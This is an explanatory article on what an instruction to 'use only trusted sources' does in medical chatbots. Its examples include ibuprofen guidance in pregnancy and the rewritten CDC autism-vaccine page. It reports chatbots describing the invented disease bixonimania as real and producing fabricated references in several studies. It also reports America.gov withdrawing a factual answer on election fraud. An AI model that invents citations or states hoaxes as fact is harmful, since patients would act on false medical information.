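# Telling a chatbot to use only trusted sources for medical answers: what the instruction guarantees

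## The instruction, and where a chatbot's answer comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer medical questions in ordinary language. The health-policy organisation KFF found in March 2026 that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, as Tanatarova reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026). Chatbots also make mistakes that a layperson can't easily spot. Consumer and health organisations have therefore begun to publish advice on how to phrase medical questions, which often includes telling the chatbot to use only trusted sources.

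Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, which also ran in the May 2026 issue of the organisation's health newsletter, sets out three steps. The reader first tells the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable medical journals. The reader then follows the links to check that the sources are trustworthy and the summary is accurate, and finally talks to a doctor. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives milder advice, which is to always ask chatbots to cite credible sources, such as the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Mayo Clinic.

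"Rely only on" restricts where the content of the answer comes from, while "cite" applies to the references printed next to it. A chatbot could cite trusted sources and still take its content from elsewhere, and a reader would have trouble telling, because the answer shows its references but not where its content came from. Consumer Reports evidently doesn't think the typed instruction is enough, since it also sends readers to the links and a doctor. But many people will stop after typing the instruction, so it matters what the instruction does by itself.

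### Three places an answer can come from

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its answers can come from three places.

One source of a chatbot's answer is parametric memory, meaning what the model can state from training alone. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters but does not store the FDA's pages separately from forum posts, so the model cannot select or exclude either one on request. An answer that uses only parametric memory is called closed-book.

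Another is a document that someone supplies, such as a leaflet the user pastes into the chat. The document becomes part of the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: instructions, the question and any documents.

The last is search, in which software fetches pages and places text from them in the context for the model to use in its answer. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that retrieves from the web. Retrieval adds text to the context but removes nothing from parametric memory, so an answer that uses search can mix the two, sometimes within a sentence.

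Users often don't know whether a chatbot has searched the web for its answer. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or when someone explicitly asks for a search. It answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts and science fundamentals, or on content already in the conversation. ChatGPT works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also select Search themselves. Drug safety questions don't fit neatly into either category, because regulators revise their answers to questions that seem settled, such as whether a common painkiller is safe in pregnancy.

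### One search-backed answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "Is ibuprofen safe at 24 weeks of pregnancy?" and adds the Consumer Reports sentence, and the chatbot does run a search.

ChatGPT typically starts by rewriting what the user typed into one or more targeted search queries. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and ChatGPT may send narrower queries after it gets the first results. If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory feature, details from earlier chats can also affect the query. The rewritten query might replace the words "government websites" with "FDA" or "NHS", or it might leave them out.

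A search service then returns a ranked list of results. OpenAI says only that its ranking uses multiple factors intended to help people find relevant, reliable information. A website is eligible only if it allows OpenAI's crawler, so an excellent hospital page on a site that blocks the crawler may never appear. Some organisations' ChatGPT accounts search stored copies of pages instead of the live web, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says the results may not indicate when OpenAI stored the copy.

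The chatbot then reads what it found. With Anthropic's basic search tool, every result goes into the model's context, relevant or not; in newer versions, Claude writes code that filters the results first. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a model often consults more pages than it cites. A wellness blog can therefore be in the context while the model writes its answer, but not appear among the links.

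The model then generates its answer, drawing on everything in the context and on its parametric memory. The user's instruction is just more text in that context. It makes some answers more likely than others, and the user can also use it to ask the model to abstain (decline to answer) if the permitted evidence doesn't settle the question. The instruction does not filter out sentences that come from unapproved sources.

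The last step is adding citations to the answer. Anthropic's tool returns the address and title of each cited page, with up to 150 characters of the cited content. OpenAI's tool marks the part of the answer that each link belongs to. OpenAI warns users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells them to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

| Step | What a typed sentence can influence | What it cannot control |
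| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding to search | An explicit request makes a search likelier | Whether the search tool is available at all |
| Query | Names of agencies may enter the query | The exact words that reach the search service |
| Ranked results | Only indirectly, through the query | The index, the ranking, the age of stored copies |
| Pages read | Which results the model opens or favours | What the tool loads into the context |
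| Text | Which material the answer leans on; abstention | How much parametric memory contributes |
| Citations | Which kinds of source appear, and how often | Whether each page supports its sentence |

The top row has a hard limit, which OpenAI states in a separate guide for people building AI agents, also called *Web search*. If a developer has left out the search tool, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on. Someone using such a chatbot will get an answer without web search even if they include the Consumer Reports sentence.

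### Four ways to impose a source rule

The typed request is the weakest of four measures, and the only one that works in any chatbot without special settings.

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the company running the chatbot gives the model, separate from what the user types. A hospital could write the same rule there once for all its patients. Developers can also use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. Companies generally train their models to give system prompt instructions more weight than a user's message, but these instructions are still text in the context, and nothing enforces them either.

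An allowlist is a list of web domains that software restricts a search to. OpenAI's developer guide shows a typed instruction and an allowlist side by side, both for questions about semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. The first is a prompt to prioritise reliable sources, such as peer-reviewed research and health organisations like the WHO and CDC. The second limits the search to five sites: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the WHO, the CDC and the FDA. With the prompt alone, the search can still return a Reddit thread, which the model then has to ignore, whereas the allowlist should keep the thread out of the results.

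Even so, the allowlist governs only the search. In that same sample the search is optional, so the model could in principle answer from its training alone unless the developer uses another setting to require a search. The list also works by domain, so permitting the FDA's site permits everything on it, including old pages.

Ordinary users can set an allowlist in at least one product. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a mode for compiling long reports in which the user can enter a list of sites. ChatGPT searches only those sites unless the setting "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" is on, in which case it can search the whole web but gives the listed sites more weight. The typed instruction resembles prioritizing sites, though a user who writes "only" probably wants to restrict the search to them.

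The last measure is a closed document collection, in which the system retrieves from a fixed set of files and has no access to the web. Deep research in ChatGPT can by default use both uploaded files and the public web, so uploading files does not by itself create a closed collection. In *Restrict Deep Research to provided files*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer asks whether a setting can limit Google's research tool to supplied files or whether an instruction in the prompt is the only option. The person who replied called this a very reasonable feature request and said it was on the roadmap for the next version. At that time, then, the developer could ask the model to use only those files but had no setting to enforce it. Even with a properly closed collection, the model could still draw on parametric memory.

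### The official answer on ibuprofen at 24 weeks

Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like naproxen and diclofenac. On 15 October 2020, the FDA (2020) recommended that pregnant women avoid NSAIDs from 20 weeks. The prescribing information had previously set the threshold at 30 weeks. From around 20 weeks, the baby's kidneys produce most of the amniotic fluid, and NSAIDs can in rare cases harm the kidneys and lower the fluid. The agency had 35 reported cases through 2017, all serious, and could not determine how likely the problem is for any one woman. If a health professional considers an NSAID necessary between 20 and 30 weeks, the FDA advises using the lowest effective dose for the shortest time.

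The date of the advice matters because the woman, at 24 weeks, is between the two thresholds. She is six weeks short of the warning in advice written before the change, but four weeks past its start in advice written since.

Other official advice is now similar, though it varies in firmness. MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, a US government page last revised in September 2023, tells patients not to take the drug around or after 20 weeks of pregnancy unless a doctor tells them to. *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* (2023), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, advises women to avoid NSAIDs from week 20 unless a health professional says otherwise, and rules them out after 28 weeks. BUMPS, a British series of leaflets on medicines in pregnancy, recommends paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) as the usual alternative and asks women to see a doctor before taking any NSAID. *Pregnancy,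 breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*, from the British health service, the NHS, has the softest wording. It does not usually recommend ibuprofen in pregnancy, especially after 20 weeks, but says a course of up to three days "may be OK" depending on the stage and the reason. The NHS last reviewed that page in November 2021, before the MHRA's advice, and the next review was due in November 2024.

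The current answer is that a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant should not take ibuprofen unless her doctor or another health professional has specifically advised it.

An official page can still lead to a different answer. FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, an undated page on the agency's website, carries the older warning and does not mention 20 weeks. It tells pregnant women to ask a health professional before use and adds that it is especially important not to take ibuprofen "during the last 3 months of pregnancy", which begin at about 28 weeks. A chatbot that retrieved only this page could accurately report, with a link to a government website, that the special warning does not yet apply at 24 weeks.

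### Six things the instruction may seem to promise

Someone who types "rely only on trusted sources" and gets back a tidy answer with links may believe any of the following:

1. The search covered only approved pages.
2. The answer cites only approved pages.
3. The cited pages exist.
4. The cited pages state or entail the claims attached to them. This is citation support.
5. The answer came from the cited pages, and nobody merely matched them to it afterwards. This is citation faithfulness.
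6. The answer is right for this person.

The ibuprofen example shows that an answer can keep some of these promises and break others. A system with an allowlist containing only the FDA's website could find the label page, summarise it correctly and link to it. That would keep the first five promises, but the woman at 24 weeks would still get a threshold that the FDA changed in 2020. A closed-book answer could give her the correct 20-week threshold but cite an FDA document that doesn't exist.

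The sixth promise also depends on facts about the patient that aren't on any website. MedlinePlus advises patients to tell their doctor about kidney disease, heart disease and blood thinners before they take ibuprofen. The typed question includes none of these details, and an instruction to use only trusted sources won't supply them.

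## What counts as a trusted medical source

The sentence that Consumer Reports recommends names three kinds of source, each with a different criterion for trust. For "major medical institutions" it is who published the page, for "government websites" it is which site hosts the page, and for "studies in reputable medical journals" it is the type of document and the checks it passed. These criteria usually select the same pages. When they don't, a user who types only "trusted sources" leaves the model to choose which criterion to apply.

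### Four meanings of "trusted"

Trust by institution means accepting a page because an organisation such as the CDC or the Mayo Clinic published it. Most people judge medical information this way, which is sensible because a large health body employs specialists whom a patient could never consult. But an institution publishes many things, from treatment guidelines to press releases, and its leadership can change.

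Allowlists judge a source by its web domain because software can check an address instantly, but the address shows only where a page is stored. Larson (2025), a scientist with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, wrote to the US health department to demand that the CDC remove a page on vaccines and autism, and the letter is now on the department's website. A rule that admits all US government websites therefore admits both the CDC page and a letter that calls it false and harmful.

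Judging sources by document type relies on a rough ranking of medical evidence. A guideline gives recommendations from a panel that has weighed the research. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. A trial assigns people to treatments, usually at random, and compares the results. A preprint is a manuscript posted online before peer review, when other scientists check it for a journal. Preprints rank lowest of the four, but a strict rule about types can also exclude good evidence. Researchers rarely test drugs in pregnant women, and the FDA's 2020 warning about ibuprofen in pregnancy drew on reported cases. A user who asked about taking ibuprofen at 24 weeks and demanded "only randomised trials" could miss that warning.

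Trust by process depends on how a publisher reviews its texts, whether it corrects errors after publication, and whether it discloses the interests of the people involved. These practices come closest to what makes a source reliable, but outsiders can seldom see them, because a web page looks the same whether or not a specialist approved it.

### The National Academy of Medicine's principles

The US National Academy of Medicine, a nonprofit that advises on health policy, worked out a standard in 2021 that is mostly about process. Its paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, sets out three principles:

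1. A credible source is science-based. Its information matches the best evidence available at the time and meets recognised standards for producing and reviewing scientific content.
2. It is objective, which means that it takes steps to limit the influence of financial and other conflicts of interest.
3. It is transparent and accountable. It discloses the limits of its information, its conflicts of interest and its mistakes.

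The academy wrote the principles for social media companies deciding which health accounts to promote, but added that the public might use them too. CMSS (2022), an association of US medical specialty societies, reports that Google and YouTube supported the work. An international group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the medical publisher BMJ then evaluated the principles. In February 2022 the WHO and the academy encouraged digital platforms to apply them globally, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO and NAM encourage digital platforms* (2022).

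The 2021 paper covered only US organisations, mainly nonprofit and government bodies that already go through some form of vetting or accreditation. A second paper with the same main title, *Identifying credible sources of health information in social media*, covered unaccredited nonprofits, companies and individuals. It also acknowledged that judging sources may not be enough and that platforms may need to assess the content too. An organisation that has met all three principles for years can still publish a page that does not meet them.

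### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC stated at the top of its page on autism and vaccines that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". Below that, in large type, was the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism." The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the rest of the page summarised some of the CDC's own studies, none of which had found a causal link.

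The new version opens by describing the statement in the old heading as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has yet to exclude a causal role for the vaccines given to infants. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The old heading is still there, but with an asterisk, and a note at the bottom says it was kept because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the senator who chairs the Senate's health committee. A chatbot could quote either the heading or the opening sentence and link to the same page.

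Andrew Nixon, the health department's communications director, defended the change to the CDC's web page on autism and vaccines as a "common-sense update" that reflected a commitment to transparency and "gold standard science". In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, he argues that studies have not definitively ruled out an association and that health agencies have ignored research on possible biological mechanisms. The page cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Nixon also told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public as *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), that the department had begun a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism.

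The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) rejected this. Its president, Susan Kressly, cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, conducted by independent researchers in seven countries and covering over 5.6 million people. She said their conclusion that there is no link was "clear and unambiguous". The Autism Science Foundation, a research charity, said it was "appalled". Its president, Alison Singer, conceded that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, but said the existing research had answered the question.

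Singer's concession is central to the dispute. If researchers find the same autism rate in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, they have shown that any effect is too small for their study to detect. A larger study can detect smaller effects, but no study can rule out an effect of any size. If a safety claim counted as evidence-based only once studies had definitively ruled out harm, no safety claim about any medicine would qualify.

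The new page also contains a narrower argument, quoted by Larson, that no studies support the claim that the vaccines American babies receive in their first year do not cause autism. Much of the best-known research does concern the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which children usually get after their first birthday. But researchers have also looked for harm from thimerosal (a preservative once used in several infant vaccines), from the aluminium in others, and from the total number of vaccines, and have repeatedly found no association with autism.

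Larson's letter also shows how the page uses its references. The page states that about one in two surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. Larson traces this to a 2006 survey in which 77 of 150 parents responded and 42 of them blamed vaccination. The page also reports a threefold risk of autism among newborns who received the hepatitis B vaccine. That figure comes from a study with 33 autistic children, nine of whom had received the vaccine, and a federal review found the evidence insufficient. The page mentions the review's finding, but a chatbot condensing the passage into one sentence might leave it out, and its answer could then badly mislead a parent despite having an official link and an accurate figure.

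The page is as trustworthy as it was the day before if judged by its institution and domain, but not if judged by the process behind it. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had devised the change without consulting the relevant staff, whereas specialists at two of the agency's centres had handled earlier changes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered it personally. None of this appeared on the page, so a chatbot would have needed news coverage to learn of it. An instruction to use only government websites and medical institutions would tend to exclude that coverage.

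Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that an updated version of the CDC's statement in July 2026 still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that a month later, Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

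The CDC's rewrite reverses the usual advantage of having a chatbot search. A model that learned about vaccines mostly from text written before November 2025 could answer correctly from its training. If the user tells it to search and rely on the CDC, it may retrieve the new page and give a worse answer. Searching official sources does help with ibuprofen, because the FDA's revision improved the advice.

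### America.gov and the promise of official sources

Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that on 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services. Users are promised "simple answers only from official government sources". This is a narrower version of the Consumer Reports instruction, with the government setting the rule. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot's developers had help from two commercial models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

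Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. The chatbot can therefore give wrong answers even if it keeps its promise to use only official sources, because those sources can be wrong.

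Gounder also writes that, on the day of the launch, Kennedy claimed that patients can turn to AI for a second opinion and that it knows far more than any American doctor. A chatbot that draws on Kennedy's own agencies is a poor source of a second opinion on what those agencies have published.

The first days also showed that answers can change while the sources stay the same. On launch day, the chatbot told users who asked about fraud in the 2020 presidential election that official federal assessments had found none "at a scale that changed the outcome". A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". The news agency AFP reported the change in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). AFP could not establish whether the administration had adjusted the settings.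 The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable federal information.

These were political questions, so they are weak evidence about how America.gov treats medicine. The chatbot also did not always repeat its owners' views. On the second day it still cited the government's own price statistics to contradict President Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever. But a promise about sources does not cover which questions a chatbot answers. Whoever runs it can decide that, for instance through the system prompt, and the user sees only the result.

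### Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would pick up a fake disease. It first appeared on 15 March 2024, in two posts on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May on the academic network SciProfiles, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026).

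The team left enough clues that anyone who read the papers would have spotted the joke. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser", as Smithsonian Magazine explains, and one paper includes thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*.

Chatbots still presented bixonimania as a real disease. The Slop, an online news site, reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and the search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. In 2026 ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that the disease was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later, according to Futurism. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

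No one knows how many people received the false diagnosis. A viral thread put the number at 40 million, but the newsletter AI Central found that this figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets each day and had no connection to bixonimania.

A rule about document types would have excluded both the blog posts and the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström told Smithsonian Magazine that preprints are "academia's sort of tabloids" because anything can end up there, and was surprised at how seriously the systems took them. The hoax tested whether fake papers would reach chatbots' answers, but not whether asking for trusted sources would have kept them out.

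Peer review would not have been a complete defence either. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal from the large scientific publisher Springer Nature. Their paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of darkened skin around the eyes, linked to blue light. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Before then, a chatbot that used only peer-reviewed journals could have found the paper and cited it.

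### Retracted papers and outdated guidance

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. The journal usually leaves the text online with a notice attached, so that readers can see what it withdrew and why. The paper therefore keeps its web address, its authors and its journal's name. Copies on other websites may lack the notice, and later papers that cited the retracted paper do not change.

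The autism dispute began with such a paper. In 1998 *The Lancet*, one of the world's leading medical journals, published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Investigators later found the study to be fraudulent, and the journal retracted it in 2010. For 12 years, it met the standard of appearing in a reputable medical journal. Newer cases keep arising. In June 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* that three studies Kennedy had favoured faced retraction or scrutiny.

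Whether a chatbot's answer reflects a retraction depends on where the answer comes from. An answer written without searching cannot reflect a retraction issued after the model's training. Even if the training text included both the paper and the retraction notice, the paper's claim may have appeared far more often than its retraction. A search can find the notice if the tool fetches the journal's current page and passes the part containing the notice to the model.

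Outdated guidance is harder to catch because it usually carries no notice. Nobody retracted the FDA's page with the old ibuprofen label, and it is still an official document. The NHS page at least shows its review dates, so a reader or a model can detect that the next review is overdue. A user can ask a chatbot for the date of each source, but this doesn't help when a page is undated.

### Trusting a publisher and trusting a claim

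Trusting a publisher means expecting most of what it publishes to be right, which is different from believing a particular claim because of the evidence for it. Readers usually can't assess medical evidence themselves, so trusting the publisher is a reasonable shortcut. But it is a judgment about the publisher's work on average. Even if 99% of an agency's pages are accurate, that figure is little help in judging a page that political appointees have just rewritten.

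Experts disagreed about how much the CDC's new page should reduce trust in the rest of its work. One researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that apart from the vaccine update, most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful. Debra Houry, the agency's former chief medical officer, would not trust it on autism at all. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist, went further in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, asking why anyone should trust the CDC. The first view seems the most useful for someone with a medical question because it lets them keep using a large body of good information, but it is also the hardest to follow because they have to know which page to ignore.

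The table applies the four meanings of trust to documents that could each lead a chatbot to a wrong or incomplete answer.

| Document | Institution | Domain | Document type | Process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC autism page since November 2025 | Passes | Passes | Unclear: an agency web page, neither guideline nor review | Fails: appointees bypassed the specialists |
| Bixonimania preprints | Fail | Fail, unless the list includes preprint sites | Fail | Fail |
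| *Cureus* paper before its retraction | Passes: large scientific publisher | Depends on the list | Passes as a journal article | Passes on paper: peer-reviewed |
| 1998 *Lancet* study before its retraction | Passes | Passes | Weak: 12 children and no comparison group | Passes on paper: peer-reviewed |
| FDA page with the old ibuprofen label | Passes | Passes | Passes: official drug labelling | Unclear: no date |

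Only the preprints are easy to reject. Judging a source by the process behind it works best on the CDC page, but only for someone who knows how the page came about. A reader using that test would have accepted the two journal papers until the journals acted.

Checking a claim against several sources helps if the sources are independent. The *Cureus* paper and the preprints had different authors, but everything in them about bixonimania came from the same invention. An America.gov answer that cites the CDC likewise adds nothing to the CDC's page. The AAP's statement is a useful additional check because the AAP does not answer to the health secretary and bases its position on research from seven countries.

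### What the word "trusted" leaves to the model

Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and adds "use only trusted sources". The CDC and the AAP both fit that description, and they now contradict each other. The model has to choose one, combine them or report the disagreement, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The answer therefore depends on what the search returns and on the model's source preference, its tendency to favour a claim because of who is named as the source.

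The model also has to decide whether preprints and hospital marketing pages count, how old a page may be, and whether to abstain if the only qualifying sources are weak. It usually makes these choices without listing them. Two users who type the same instruction may have different sources in mind, and neither will learn which definition the model applied.

Users who name sources make some of these choices themselves, but they have to name good ones. The Reagan-Udall Foundation and OpenAI's developer guide both use the CDC as an example. That is a sound suggestion for most questions, but for a question about vaccines and autism, it leads to the rewritten page. A user could avoid this by naming the AAP instead, but only if they already knew about the dispute.

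A more careful request would name at least two organisations that do not answer to the same officials, and ask for the date of each page and any disagreement between them. This should at least reveal the conflict between the CDC and the AAP on vaccines and autism, and could prompt the model to compare the old ibuprofen label with the FDA's 2020 warning. The request would still not guarantee that the chatbot complies, and a chatbot that cannot search has no current pages to compare.

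## Asking for trusted references when the model cannot search

A chatbot that has no search tool, or doesn't use it, answers from memory even when told to "rely only on trusted sources." It can't look up which parts of what it learned in training came from a trusted page, but it can still write in the style of a health agency and list references, some of which may not exist.

### Why the model has no record of its sources

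During training, the model works through a passage piece by piece, predicting what comes next. Software compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that text more likely. Nothing in this procedure makes the model store where a passage came from. If a page names its publisher, the model is trained to predict the name in the same way as the rest of the text.

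The model learns to associate sources with claims from sentences people write, such as "the FDA recommends avoiding NSAIDs from 20 weeks", so it can often state an agency's position correctly without a search. But anyone could have written those sentences, and a model that has seen a misquotation many times may repeat it and attribute it to the agency.

Researchers have tried to train models to link facts to their sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) treats learning a fact and linking it to its source as two separate goals, and adds training for the second. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave each training document an identifier. Putting the identifier at the end of the document worked less well than adding training in both directions, from source to fact and from fact to source. The second method raised citation precision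 by up to 30.2 percentage points on two small models. A user can't add this kind of training by giving the chatbot an instruction.

Most researchers avoid the problem by having the system retrieve documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts 18 studies that tested whether models without retrieval could attribute their text to sources, and 73 in which the system retrieved documents first.

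### "According to" prompting

An early experiment suggested that wording alone could help. In *According to* (2023), Weller, Marone and colleagues added phrases naming a source to ordinary questions and gave the models no documents. Most of their tests used the wording "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia", which is close to what Consumer Reports recommends.

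They measured the effect by taking every run of 25 characters in an answer, about five words, and checking whether it occurred anywhere in the named collection:

overlap = runs found in the collection ÷ all runs in the answer

Complete Wikipedia pages had a 99.9% overlap with Wikipedia, and a random mix of other documents had about 17%. On one set of general questions, the added sentence raised ChatGPT's overlap with Wikipedia from 32.8% to 37.0%. When the team named PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, overlap with PubMed rose from 54.1% to 59.6% and accuracy from 48.2% to 49.6% on questions based on research abstracts. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, both rose by less than one percentage point.

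These gains are modest, and naming a source in the prompt didn't restrict the model to it. When the prompt named PubMed, about 40% of the runs in the first set of answers still did not occur there. Some of those will have been fair paraphrases, which the measure can't detect. It also can't show that a matching phrase came from PubMed, since the same words may appear on thousands of other pages. An answer could also score well by combining phrases from several articles into a claim that appears in none of them.

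When the prompt told ChatGPT not to use any information from Wikipedia, overlap on the general questions fell only from 32.8% to 32.0%. Asking for information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5%. If the model could filter its memory by source, the instruction to avoid Wikipedia should have had the larger effect. I think the numbers most likely reflect a change of style, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate style from content.

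Weller and colleagues also warn that text can match a source and still be wrong. One model, asked to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, the US mascot for preventing forest fires, answered "Only you can remember". The Wikipedia prompt made the model's explanation match Wikipedia more closely but did not correct the answer. A follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), used training instead of prompting, teaching models to prefer whichever of their own answers overlapped more with the collection.

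### A date rule that models followed with invented references

"According to" prompting concerns the wording of an answer. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) examined the references models give and how they change when the user adds a rule. They wrote 144 prompts, such as "What evidence supports...", divided evenly among six fields, including medicine and health. Four models answered without retrieval: Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights, Qwen 2.5-14B and LLaMA 3.1-8B.

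Each model answered every prompt under five conditions. The baseline asked for one academic paragraph with exactly five citations. The second condition added a strict range of publication years. The third asked for a literature survey with eight citations, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined all three rules. The models gave 2,880 answers containing 17,443 citations.

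A program then looked for each citation in Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers of papers (DOIs), and in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. It scored how well the best candidate matched:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the journal or conference names, each from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A reference counted as existing if its overall score was at least 0.85, as unresolved if it was at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and as fabricated if it was lower or there was no candidate match.

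Suppose a model invents a paper on ibuprofen in pregnancy. The closest real paper has an 80% similar title, half of the surnames match, and the year and journal are the same. The score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.78, so the program would label the invented paper unresolved.

The table gives the share of citations that the program labelled as existing.

| Model | Baseline | Date range | Survey | No claims about training documents | All three rules |
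| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.475 | 0.349 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.019 | 0.203 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.008 |

The date range was the most harmful single rule, although no model broke it in more than 2.6% of its citations. Of the 720 references GPT-4o produced under this rule, about one had a date outside the permitted years and only about 14 could be matched to a real paper. Checking the dates would therefore have caught almost none of the unmatched references.

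A model can satisfy a date rule by printing a permitted year, and a rule about reputable journals by printing "*The Lancet*", even if the paper doesn't exist. A reference is real only if its title, authors, journal and year all belong to the same paper. In references whose parts each looked fine, Zhao and colleagues found real journals paired with titles those journals never published, surnames from the right field recombined into new teams, and titles that closely paraphrased those of real papers.

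Part of the fall probably comes from the date ranges. Every range ended in 2025 and half covered five years or less, so the models had to draw on the literature they had seen least of in training. The request for exactly five citations also ruled out a shorter list. Both Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o supplied five on average, though a reader would have been better off with one real paper and an admission that the model could recall no others.

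A more demanding request doesn't always make citations worse. In the survey condition, Claude Sonnet's share of existing citations rose to 0.475, perhaps because a broad survey lets a model use the well-known papers it remembers best. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models reproduce a paper's details more accurately when it has more citations. A request for trusted medical sources might have a similar effect if it steers the model towards famous trials. The size of the fall under the date rule can't be applied to the Consumer Reports sentence, which restricts sources by trust rather than date.

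The automatic labels are also imperfect. When the team checked 100 citations by hand, they agreed with the program on 75. The "existing" label was reliable, with 31 of 32 correct, but of 35 unresolved citations, 16 were invented, four were real and 15 remained unclear. If those proportions held for all the citations, Claude Sonnet's share of real references would have fallen from about 0.43 to 0.18, which is still a large drop. The check covered only whether a paper exists, not whether it supports the claim. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

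### Newer medical tests

The cleanest recent medical test still found many invented references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 for ten peer-reviewed references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. They switched off retrieval, required references from 2020 or later, and explicitly told the models not to fabricate any. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced them.

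In the study, 85 references (28%) did not exist, and 165 (55%) had at least one error, counting the invented ones. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The prompt was closer to the Consumer Reports instruction than the one in the date experiment, because it asked for a trusted type of document, peer-reviewed work. There was no comparison group without that request, so it may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent invented references. Asking for exactly ten recent references may also have encouraged invention, as in the earlier experiment.

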